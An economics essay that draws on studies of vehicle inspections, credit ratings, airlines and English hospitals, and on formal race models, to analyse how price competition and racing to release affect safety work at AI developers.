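New York State fixes the price of a car inspection at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations cannot compete on price. Most stations also repair cars, and a regular customer may bring in over $2,000 a year in servicing. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year. Stations can therefore gain much more from keeping a customer than from the inspection fee, which gives them a reason to help cars pass. A mechanic can do this by erasing the fault codes stored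 in the car's computer.

Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, from an average of 93 percent. About one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. Bennett and colleagues cannot observe cheating directly, and busy areas might differ from quiet ones in other ways. However, nearby rivals did not raise pass rates at stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles and have no customers to lose. Nearby rivals also had almost no effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around.

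The effect also disappeared where a stricter test rule made cheating harder. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing its code, but the car's self-checks then show as incomplete until someone has driven it for a while. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from 2000 or earlier but only one on newer cars. Each nearby competing station raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had practically no effect on the newer ones.

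New stations responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead the race to the bottom. Their estimates suggest a more limited conclusion, because a new station with no rivals nearby passed almost one percentage point fewer cars than an established one. It would need more than four nearby rivals to become the more lenient, and the average station had 1.6.

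*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, using over 15 million inspections of older vehicles. The government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area, and between 2013 and 2024 it let additional companies into 13 areas. When a rival arrived, the share of cars that passed at the existing company rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90 to about 95 percent, so the share of cars rejected for emissions fell by about half.

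Most of the change came when a monopoly ended, and further rivals added little. This could explain the small effect in New York, where most stations already had competition within driving distance. Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several inspection companies, and also found almost no effect, despite other evidence of cheating there. If competition between AI developers worked similarly, most of the damage would have come with the second serious competitor, and adding or removing one developer now would make little difference.

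The Chilean companies came close to a pure race to the bottom. They competed for a fixed number of cars and could lose their licences for cheating, so they would have been better off if they had all stayed honest, but they failed to do so. Air pollution rose by about 20 percent in places where a new company entered. That figure is less reliable than the pass rates, because the government mostly added companies where the number of vehicles was growing, and more traffic also causes more pollution.

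Companies that issue bonds have a similar interest in lenient credit ratings, and they pay the agencies that rate them. Moody's and S&P dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Those ratings also matched the bonds' market yields less closely and became worse at predicting which companies would default. This loss of accuracy suggests that the ratings did not rise simply because the companies had become safer.

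The comparison relies on the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, but the reasons for this may also have affected ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, tried to control for such differences between industries and found no remaining link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The evidence that competition inflates ratings is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes vehicle inspections more lenient.

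### Where competition improved quality

David Matsa's *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry* (2011) studied how often shops ran out of goods, using data from the staff who collect prices for the American consumer price index and note missing items. Shops facing more competition ran out less often, and competition from Walmart reduced shortages at large chains by about a third.

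Walmart's low prices put pressure on its rivals' margins, but those rivals also had to improve their service. Cutting spending on stock was risky because customers notice an empty shelf immediately and can shop elsewhere. However, Walmart chose where to open, and some of those places may have been improving anyway. Running out of stock is also a frequent and harmless failure, so it is a poor guide to how a company would treat a rare and dangerous one.

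### The conditions that matter for AI developers

| Industry | Can the customer judge the quality? | Who bears most of the harm? | What competition or thin margins did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarkets | Yes, at once | The customer | Fewer shortages |
| Airlines | Hardly | Passengers | More accidents after less profitable years, mainly at smaller airlines; no visible change after deregulation |
| Banks | Hardly, and insured depositors need not try | The insurance fund | More risk |
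| Vehicle emissions tests | Yes, but wants leniency | The public | More cars passed |
| Credit ratings | Yes, but wants leniency | Investors | Probably higher and less accurate ratings |

Competition should push AI developers to improve everyday reliability, much as it does supermarkets. The same reasoning does not apply to rare catastrophes, because customers cannot judge the risk and do not expect to bear most of the harm.

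Passengers barely punish an airline for a crash, even though passengers bear the harm, so bearing the harm does not make customers punish unsafe companies if they cannot judge the risk. Customers who bear the harm can still limit the damage. In Chile, inspection companies became equally lenient about emissions and about safety defects such as worn brakes, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in traffic accidents. Drivers may have noticed the bad brakes and repaired them later, whereas few would pay to fix an emissions fault that harms only other people.

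Some AI customers also want a laxer standard, as the complaints about Fable 5's restrictions show. But many of the blocked requests were probably harmless, so these customers were more like drivers whose clean cars had failed an emissions test than owners of polluting cars. A developer that relaxes its safeguards under competitive pressure may be correcting such errors or letting dangerous requests through, and customers would welcome either. Telling which has happened requires measuring both how many harmful requests the safeguards let through and how many harmless ones they block. If developers choose and pay the evaluators who measure this, the evaluators will have the same incentive to be lenient as rating agencies do.

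Financial weakness is a bigger concern for some developers than others. Google and Meta resemble the large airlines, since they can pay for safety work out of other profits when AI earns little. Anthropic has committed to huge spending on computing power, but its high margins and rapid growth in early 2026 gave it large expected profits to protect. The airline and banking studies suggest watching smaller developers most closely, along with any developer whose expected profits collapse in a price war.

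AI developers differ most from airlines in how they are regulated. The FAA requires aircraft, crews and maintenance to meet minimum standards before anyone flies, which probably did much to keep price competition from making flying more dangerous. Fable 5 did not need a comparable certificate before its launch. Rules alone may achieve little if they are easy to break. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits of its inspection stations in 2010 and suspended or revoked 175 licences, yet competition still led stations to pass older cars that should have failed. A minimum standard for AI would have to be one that developers could not easily pretend to meet.

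## What rivals compete on when prices hold steady

If falling prices weaken the incentive to pay for safety, steady prices should strengthen it, because they leave a developer with more money from each sale. But developers still compete for the same customers, and may spend that money on whatever attracts them. When the US government fixed air fares, airlines competed mainly by flying more often. But when the English health service fixed the price of hospital treatment, heart-attack patients became more likely to survive in places where hospitals had more competitors.

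### Why a price stays the same

A developer may leave its list price unchanged, as Anthropic did with its top models from June to November 2026. A rival can undercut that price at any time, so the developer keeps its margin only while customers think its product is worth the difference.

Rivals may also match a price without agreeing to. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the same headline price as Fable 5.1. Metrick and Zeckhauser show why sellers whose products differ in quality might prefer to charge the same price when some buyers cannot judge quality. A lower price could reveal which product is worse. With a single price, the sellers compete less on price and fewer customers buy. Competition law treats matched prices differently from agreed ones, though customers may pay the same either way.

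When a regulator fixes the price for everyone, as New York does for car inspections, no firm can win customers by charging less. Such industries therefore show what happens when price competition stops completely, as it never has in AI.

### How a firm decides what to improve

At a fixed price, a firm that cares only about profit improves its product to sell more of it. It raises each quality, such as speed, accuracy or safety, until

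*(p − c) × ∂Q/∂q = ∂K/∂q*

Here *p* is the price, *c* the cost of serving one more unit, *q* the level of quality, *Q* the number of units sold and *K* the total cost of providing the quality. The left side is the margin times the extra sales from a small improvement, and the right side is the cost of that improvement. Customers can respond only to qualities they can see, and the margin is the same for every quality, so the firm spends most on the qualities that attract the most customers per dollar.

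White (1972), in *Quality Variation When Prices Are Regulated*, complained that economists studying price regulation had neglected its effect on quality. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, pointed out that even when buyers can see quality, prices don't show how much it is worth to customers who would buy anyway.

Suppose 90 of a developer's 100 customers would each pay $1,000 a year more for a safeguard but would stay even if the developer didn't add it, and the other ten do not care. The safeguard is worth $90,000 a year to customers, yet at a fixed price the developer earns nothing by adding it. Beil, Kaserman and Ford (1995), in *Entry and Product Quality Under Price Regulation*, cite Spence's result that a monopoly with a regulated price supplies too little quality. Competition lets those 90 customers switch to a rival, but that helps only if they can tell which rival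 has the safeguard.

### Where a protected margin goes

Suppose a developer can spend on capability or safety in steps of $100 million a year. Buyers can judge capability well but safety only poorly. The table shows how many units each step adds to sales, including sales the developer would otherwise have lost. The figures are invented.

| Step of $100 million | Units added by capability | Units added by safety |
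|---|---|---|
| First | 80m | 32m |
| Second | 60m | 10m |
| Third | 40m | 5m |
| Fourth | 25m | 3m |
| Fifth | 15m | 2m |

At a margin of $1.50 per unit, each $100 million step in spending has to add 67 million units of sales to pay for itself, so the developer spends $100 million on capability and nothing on safety. At $3.50, a step has to add only 29 million units, so the developer spends $300 million on capability and $100 million on safety. If the margin doubles to $7, capability spending rises to $500 million and safety spending stays at $100 million.

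The higher margin pays for some safety work that a price war would have eliminated, but after that the extra money goes to capability. Better information can improve safety more than another increase in the margin. If a trusted independent test tripled the sales gained from each step of safety work, the developer would spend $200 million on safety at a margin of $3.50 and $300 million at $7.

When a firm improves its product, many of the customers it gains come from rivals, who respond by improving theirs. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011) explain in *Death by Market Power* that, in the standard theory, firms keep raising quality to gain market share until their profits are zero, as long as the fixed price is above the cost of serving one more customer.

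A steady price does not guarantee a lasting profit, because a developer may have to spend most of its margin on the next model just to keep its customers. Such a developer has less to lose if they leave, which weakens the argument that high margins keep sellers honest. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* also points out that buyers cannot treat a high price as a sign of quality unless they know the seller's costs. Without that knowledge, they can't tell whether the seller has a large margin or the product is expensive to make.

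### When buyers see prices better than quality

Dranove and Satterthwaite (1992), in *Monopolistic Competition When Price and Quality are Imperfectly Observable*, modelled a market in which buyers search among sellers at a cost and observe price and quality imperfectly. Retailers add different markups to the manufacturer's price, and buyers have different tastes. Each manufacturer chooses the price and quality it expects to be most profitable.

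Dranove and Satterthwaite found that clearer price information can leave a market worse off. If buyers can judge price much more accurately than quality, a firm gains many more customers by cutting its price than by spending the same amount on quality. Price competition can then become so intense that firms choose a quality far below the best level.

Developers publish token prices to the cent, although the cost of a finished task is harder to compare. Buyers know much less about safety than about price, so a pause in price cuts would remove one reason to neglect safety. However, buyers can read a benchmark score far more easily than they can judge the risk of a rare failure. The model has only one kind of quality, but its logic suggests that developers would still favour capability over safety after they stopped competing on price.

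### Regulated air fares

Until 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares on US domestic flights. *Economic regulation of domestic air transport* (Douglas and Miller, 1974) is one of the main studies of what airlines did instead of cutting fares. *The Allocation of Aircraft Between Markets Under Regulation and Deregulation* (Brown, 1989) summarises its finding that regulation held fares above the lowest average cost the airlines could have achieved, and they competed by offering more frequent flights. That required more aircraft than free competition would have, and too many of them were small ones, which cost more to run per seat.

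Passengers did gain something from the extra flights. De Vany (1975), in *The Effect of Price and Entry Regulation on Airline Output*, treated an airline's capacity as a form of quality because it affects how long passengers wait. But the shorter wait may not have been worth the fare. Suppose 600 people a day fly a route at a fixed fare of $100, and each flight has 100 seats and costs $6,000. Six full flights would cost $36,000 and bring in $60,000. If competing airlines add flights until there are ten, the cost rises to $60,000 and the profit is gone. Each passenger has then paid $100 for a trip that could have cost $60 on a fuller plane.

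GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a 1972 study in which the economist Theodore Keeler estimated that airline fares would have been lower without regulation. Keeler attributed the difference to a lack of price competition and too much competition in service, mainly through frequent flights.

Passengers can easily compare departure times but see almost nothing of an airline's maintenance. Accident rates fell steadily after deregulation, which also suggests that the earlier, higher fares had not paid for much extra safety.

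### English hospitals under negotiated prices

England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried competition between hospitals both with and without fixed prices. From 1991, local health authorities bought treatment for their populations, and hospitals competed for their contracts. The two sides could negotiate price and quality, but the buyers had very little information about quality.

Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, measured hospital quality by the share of heart-attack patients who died. According to an earlier version of the study, they counted the competing hospitals within 30 minutes' drive and followed hospitals from 1991 to 1999. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down over the next two years and then discouraged it, so the researchers could compare areas with many and few rivals both while the government promoted competition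 and after it stopped.

Competition between hospitals shortened waiting times but raised heart-attack deaths. According to Hospital Healthcare, the loss of quality more than cancelled out a 7 percent gain from better technology, and managers had moved resources to measured targets at the expense of other care. The theory predicts this result if buyers can see waiting times but not the quality of emergency care.

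It is less certain that price competition caused the deaths. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) reviews earlier research on the same market and describes a near consensus that the market never gave hospitals strong financial incentives. Some studies found that prices fell, but one found no link between competition and lower prices.

### English hospitals under fixed prices

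In 2006, the NHS began offering a choice of hospitals to every patient who needed planned treatment. By then the government was setting a price for each procedure, and hospitals earned more if they attracted more patients. Patients and their family doctors could compare waiting times through a new booking system and, later, death and infection rates on a website.

Cooper and colleagues studied 433,325 people who had heart attacks between 2002 and 2008, of whom 13.8 percent died within 30 days. They measured how many realistic choices of hospital each family doctor's patients had and compared changes in death rates before and after the 2006 reform. Death rates followed the same trend in areas with more and less competition before the reform, but afterwards fell faster where hospitals had more competition. Going from two equally sized hospitals to four meant that death rates fell by an extra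 0.39 percentage points a year. They estimate that the reform prevented about 300 deaths a year.

To check whether cities were simply improving faster than the countryside, they looked at competition between secondary schools, which is also more common in cities. It did not predict any change in heart-attack deaths. Another test used only differences in the distances from each doctor's practice to its four nearest hospitals, whose locations are largely a historical accident. The estimated effect was more than twice as large, though less precise. When they estimated each year separately, only the fall in 2007 was clearly distinguishable from chance.

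In a 2013 journal article, Gaynor and colleagues compared about 160 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. They used an index of market concentration, which is lower when patients are spread over more hospitals. They calculated it from where patients would be expected to go, given distance and similar factors, so that a good hospital's popularity wouldn't distort it. A 10 percent lower index was associated with a 2.46 percent lower death rate from heart attacks, or about a third of a percentage point. The death rate from all causes was also lower, but by less. There was no such pattern between 2001 and 2003, before the reform.

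These results are surprising if competition improves only what customers can see. Hospitals competed for planned operations such as hip replacements, while heart-attack patients generally go to the nearest hospital. Cooper and colleagues think competition improved management throughout the hospital. They also point out that family doctors refer many patients and learn how they fared, so hospitals had expert repeat customers to satisfy.

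A larger budget doesn't seem to explain the improvement either. Gaynor and colleagues found that where competition was stronger, patients spent less time in hospital and spending did not rise. The study is therefore better evidence that competition for informed customers can improve quality than that protected profit margins pay for the improvement.

The fixed price also has to be high enough, because a hospital that loses money on a patient has no financial reason to attract more like them. Cooper and colleagues cite a California study in which more competition was associated with more deaths among patients covered by Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. The researchers attributed this to Medicare paying too little for heart-attack treatment. Other research found that lower Medicare payments increased deaths, particularly where hospitals competed.

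### The dispute over the hospital studies

The English results mattered politically because Parliament was debating a bill to extend competition in the NHS. Pollock, Macfarlane and colleagues (2011) rejected the claim in a Lancet paper, *No evidence that patient choice in the NHS saves lives*. According to *A response to Pollock et al. (2011)*, by Bloom, Cooper and colleagues, the critics argued that the studies had not shown cause and effect and that heart-attack deaths were a poor measure of quality. They also thought that the spread of angioplasty, a procedure to open blocked arteries, might explain the improvement.

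Bloom and colleagues, who include the criticized researchers, replied that both studies had accounted for angioplasty and that hospitals with lower death rates had drawn patients from further away after the reform. They opposed price competition between hospitals, citing the 1990s evidence, and some of them had helped persuade the government to drop it from the bill.

A more moderate critic, writing for the Health Foundation, thought that the studies relied too heavily on routine hospital records and that competition had at best a marginal benefit. Defenders of the studies replied on a London School of Economics blog that other critics had offered no theory of how competition at fixed prices could harm quality. The California explanation is one such theory. Another is that a public-spirited hospital may already provide better care than the price covers, and lower its standards when more patients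 arrive.

The effect of the 2006 reform seems real, since it appeared under two different methods and passed several tests that could have exposed a false result. But both studies examined the same reform over nearly the same years, so they are not independent confirmations. Comparing them with the 1990s also does not isolate the effect of fixed prices, because patients had more information and choice after 2006, which may have mattered as much as how the NHS set prices.

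### AI's steady top tier

No study has traced how AI developers spend the margin from a steady price, so applying these results to them is an inference. AI prices can also change freely, and Ricard Gil, quoted in Smith School of Business' *The Quality Hit From Cartels and Monopolies*, says the evidence on competition and quality is less clear in such markets than where prices are firmly regulated.

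Even the top tier had some price competition while its headline price held steady, because Anthropic made cached input cheaper.

The steady price probably did little to slow competition on capability. As cheaper models caught up, a developer had to improve its best model or lower its price, and Anthropic and OpenAI eventually did both. Because they needed to stay ahead, they had a strong reason to spend their margins on capability.

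The shortage of computing power may have reduced the pressure somewhat. A developer that has more customers than it can serve gains few immediate sales from a better model. It still has reason to prepare for when it has more chips, and to win customers who will choose a long-term supplier before then.

Margins were under more pressure in the lower tiers, so safeguards that run on every query are harder to afford there. Safety research is easier to fund because a method developed for the flagship may also work on smaller models. A developer can therefore choose to spend the top tier's margin on safety for the whole range.

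Anthropic's account of how it tested the cheaper Opus 5.5 suggests that price changes alone are a poor guide to what a developer does about safety. The company's update to Fable 5's biology safeguards corrected needless refusals, an improvement that customers notice, as the theory predicts, but Anthropic would have had good reason to make it anyway.

### When steady prices help safety

Steady prices are most likely to improve safety when customers can recognise it, as they can with everyday reliability, or rely on someone else who can. Large buyers, insurers or independent evaluators could fill this role by comparing failures across many users.

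For rarer failures, someone has to measure the risk before customers can respond to it. About one in seven of the English heart-attack patients died, so researchers could detect an improvement within a few years. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe by counting past cases. Evaluators can test parts of that risk, such as how often a safeguard fails under attack. But incomplete measurement can do harm. In the 1990s, English hospitals reduced waiting times while less visible care got worse. Similarly, a developer whose refusal scores are published could move staff to improving them and away from protecting its model's parameters against theft.

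Where neither customers nor evaluators can judge the risk, developers mostly spend a steady margin on competing over capabilities, unless they care about safety for its own sake or a rule requires safety work. When there is such a rule, the margin especially helps smaller developers comply. For example, if a rule requires safety testing that costs $200 million a year, a developer that sells 100 million units can pay for it from a margin of $3.50 per unit ($350 million in total) but not from a margin of $1.50 ($150 million).

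Limiting prices can lower quality, so it is not a substitute for requiring quality. *Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm* (1988) examined a monopoly that sells to customers with different tastes. Both a minimum quality standard and a maximum price improved the product for customers who would pay little for quality, but the maximum price worsened it for those who would pay most. *The Upside-down Economics of Regulated and Otherwise Rigid Prices* (Mulligan and Tsui, 2016) found that a price ceiling in competitive markets can set off a downward spiral in quality that direct regulation of quality would not cause.

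## How racing to release first affects safety work

A developer that never cuts its prices can still lose customers by launching late. Suppose it has finished training a model and could test it for one more week, which would cut the chance of a serious failure from 10 to 8 percent. A failure would cost the developer $1 billion, so the extra week is worth $20 million. If its rival has not launched, waiting costs $5 million in lost sales, so the developer keeps testing. If the rival has launched, waiting costs $30 million, so the developer releases the model at once.

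The figures are invented, but they show how a rival can lead a developer to drop a test even when the model and the test stay the same. If a failure would cost society as a whole $5 billion, the week of testing is worth $100 million to society with or without the rival. Waiting also costs society less than it costs the developer, because some of the sales the developer loses go to its rival.

If two such developers compete, they may both test or both launch, because each prefers to do what it expects the other to do. A developer that doesn't know its rival's plans expects waiting to cost $5 million plus $25 million times the probability that the rival launches. It therefore tests only if it thinks that probability is below 60 percent, and it may cut a test short because of a rival launch that never happens.

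Reliable news about the rival would be enough to prevent that mistake. It would not help if waiting cost more than $20 million even when the rival also waited, because both developers would then launch regardless of what they knew.

### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the trade-off between safety and speed when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

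If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

*s = μ/(n·e)*

where *n* is the number of teams, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. A team's own safety level matters only if it wins, which becomes less likely as teams are added, while cutting corners still improves its chances by as much as before. Teams are more careful when *μ* is large, because differences in skill then decide the race and cutting corners helps less.

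The table applies the model to teams with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, three teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 33% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% |

Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to stay in contention. When all capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival also cuts safety to stay ahead, and only a leader that is far ahead can be careful without risking its lead.

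However, the risk is sometimes lower when every team's capability is public than when each team knows only its own. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, it is 42 percent if all capabilities are public and 56 percent if they are private. Adding a team can also slightly reduce the risk if teams hardly mind losing and know only their own capabilities, because the best team in a larger group tends to be more capable and can take more precautions without losing.

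### The number of competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how market structure affects the way firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival.

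If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Each firm expects to gain from reaching AGI until the number of firms passes a critical level, beyond which they still race even though each expects to lose by succeeding.

Suppose, for example, that building AGI first without a catastrophe is worth $100 billion to a firm, and that a catastrophe costs every firm $150 billion. If the winner's AI has a 45 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, winning is worth minus $12.5 billion on average, while losing to an equally careless rival is worth minus $67.5 billion. The firm would rather that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it wants to be first.

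Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI safer or more dangerous, depending on the number of firms.

### Seeing and trusting a rival's stop

In both models, firms choose once and cannot react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to what they observe. Each firm's technology advances at a steady pace until the firm stops for good. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster could end both firms' profits at any time until both have stopped.

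When the firms are level, going further alone stops being worthwhile once

*G ≤ λ*

Here *G* is the percentage rate at which a firm's profit would grow if it advanced while its rival did not. The hazard *λ* is the rate at which disaster occurs, given that it has not yet happened.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past this point in any equilibrium (a set of plans in which neither firm gains by changing its own plan). A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. Both still go further than would be best for them jointly, because each counts the profit it takes from the other as a gain.

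The effect can be large. In one of the paper's examples, the value of the market grows by 30 percent with each unit of a firm's own technology, and the hazard starts at 20 percent and keeps rising. The firms stop after about 1 unit if they split the market equally regardless of who has the better technology, but they may go on to about 3.5 units if the better technology wins a larger share.

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

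Firms find it harder to stop racing when each is slow to learn that the other has stopped. Until its rival notices, a firm that has stopped falls behind and the danger continues. If the average delay is too long, both firms may race until disaster strikes. With shorter delays they eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first, so they race slightly too long. In a numerical example, racing until disaster becomes possible only when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. A race in that example ends in disaster after one unit on average, so the delay alone is a fairly weak obstacle to stopping.

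Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. At medium levels of trust, they may either stop together or race forever. If trust is high, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most

*(k/q)²*

where *q* is the odds that a rival is willing to stop and *k* is the odds at which stopping first becomes worthwhile. In the same numerical example, with even odds and an average delay of half a unit, this limit is below 1 percent. So little trust is needed because racing is so dangerous there.

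Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can also make cooperation harder, so a modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than none. If each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, they can still stop together when news takes three units of time to arrive, because waiting for confirmation is too dangerous. When news takes one unit, waiting is safe enough that neither stops. When it takes less than about 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will quickly follow.

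All this assumes that the danger ends when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that if existing models remain dangerous, firms respond to how fast the danger grows rather than to its level. A high but constant risk gives them no reason to stop, since they bear it whether or not they do.

### When developers can keep a safe pace

Real developers can slow down and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this and adds a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, that rises at a fixed speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Firms can either race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

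The result depends on how dangerous it is to overtake safety, compared with two cutoffs:

*lower cutoff = (1 − g)(a − b)*

*upper cutoff = (1 − g)a*

Here *a* is the rate at which a firm's own full-speed development raises its profit, and *b* is the rate at which its rival's development lowers that profit. Safety advances at a fraction *g* of full speed.

For example, suppose *a* is 20 percent a year, *b* is 10 percent and safety advances at half of full speed. The cutoffs are then 5 and 10 percent a year. If the constant hazard from overtaking safety is below 5 percent a year, firms cannot keep a safe pace, so they race. Between 5 and 10 percent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 10 percent, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing at all times is not.

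A small technical improvement that lowered the hazard from 6 to 4 percent could therefore do harm by leading firms to race when they would otherwise have kept a safe pace. Faster progress in safety research works better because it lowers both cutoffs. More patient firms are also at least as willing to pace themselves as less patient ones.

In the middle range, a firm may be unable to start pacing on its own. In one example, if the rival always races, a leader that slows down until the rival catches up earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing. If the rival would join it in pacing, the leader earns more by slowing down. The firms can also sustain a safe pace if each threatens to race forever if the other speeds up.

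That threat weakens when firms can hide their progress. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals may not notice that a firm has abandoned the slower, safer pace until it releases a model. By then, the firm has built a lead. If developing safely means working at half speed and the firm hides its model for a year, its lead equals six months of full-speed work.

With the same figures and a discount rate of 30 percent a year, firms can sustain pacing if progress stays hidden for up to about ten months when the hazard is 6 percent, and up to about six years when it is 9 percent. If the hazard is at least 10 percent, they can sustain it however long progress stays hidden, while below 5 percent they cannot do so even if progress is disclosed immediately. Unlike in the 2016 model, information about rivals helps here, because firms can respond to it by slowing down together.

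*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han in which two people raced by repeatedly choosing between safe steps and faster unsafe ones. Only the player who finished ahead could lose everything, and this was more likely after more unsafe steps. Raising the maximum chance of this loss from 60 to 90 percent did not clearly change behaviour, although theory predicted more restraint. In an exploratory analysis, players' choices were linked to what their opponent had just done, who was ahead and how they themselves had started.

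### A common rule and one developer's restraint

Gan quantifies the difference between racing and a common rule. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's future profits, but a developer that reaches the more advanced AI earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

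A month's delay allows more safety research but also means another month of exposure to existing models. In the main scenario, delay lowers the total risk. A racing developer accepts another month only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, the monthly hazards added up, by at least

*N·r + κ(N − 1)π*

where *N* is the number of developers and *r* is the monthly discount rate. The prize makes up a share *π* of everything the developers have at stake, and *κ* measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning it. The first term is *N* times *r* because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second term is what it gains by taking the prize from others.

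With three developers, the required reduction is 0.083, or roughly an 8 percent chance of catastrophe when the overall risk is small. A rule setting the same research share for all developers would require a reduction of only 0.0025, because it would account for the full danger and give no developer a lead.

| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
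|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The model shows how much slower the same developers would go under a common rule if the assumptions held.

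The contest for the prize and the shared danger reinforce each other, so the share of the risk attributed to each depends on which is removed first. If Gan removes the contest first, 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If the shared-danger problem is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share is 65 percent, but it falls to 44 percent if racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. If that chance is below about 12 percent, no value of *κ* makes developers race as fast as the scenario requires. The median risk in surveys of AI researchers is 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates are not conditional on development at full speed.

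Restraint by one developer reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If only one of the three adopts the 0.06 percent research share, the other two lower theirs from 50 to just 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

Requiring more safety work without capping speed also has a limited effect. If every developer had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the racing developers would raise their research share to 75 percent, leaving no computing power to serve customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety share.

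Complete openness would slow the race as much as the common rule would. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research added. A developer that releases a model's parameters months after training falls well short of complete openness, because it keeps its head start until then and may never publish its methods.

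### How expected prices change the prize for speed

These models mostly leave price out. Gan's model has no prices or demand, and its developers earn nothing from customers during the race. The 2016 model gives the winner a fixed payoff. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, profit depends only on the firms' capabilities. Predicting a price war's effects requires working out how it would change both the prize and what a developer stands to lose.

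Suppose the developer in the testing example expects a price war to halve its margins. Once its rival has launched, a week's delay costs it $15 million instead of $30 million. If the $1 billion loss from a failure consists entirely of lawsuits and compensation, the week of testing is still worth $20 million, so the developer now keeps testing. If the loss consists entirely of future profits, it halves too, so the week is worth only $10 million and the developer still launches. The price war extends the test only if more than half of the $1 billion consists of losses that do not shrink with the margin.

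The same distinction matters in Gan's model. Each developer has a stake that it keeps even if it loses the race. The winner also gets a prize, which in the main scenario is three times as large as that stake. If the prize alone falls by two-thirds, developers cut research from 50 to about 8 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. But if a price war reduces the prize and the stake by the same proportion, the developers race exactly as before.

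A price war can also shrink the safety budget, which the model holds fixed. Gan's formula for safety progress implies that cutting safety's share of computing power from 5 to 1.25 percent would slow that progress by a quarter. Even if the developers raced no faster, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to 86 percent. In this scenario, a much smaller prize would lower the risk by more than that cut would raise it. But nobody knows whether a real price war would change the prize and the safety budget by these amounts.

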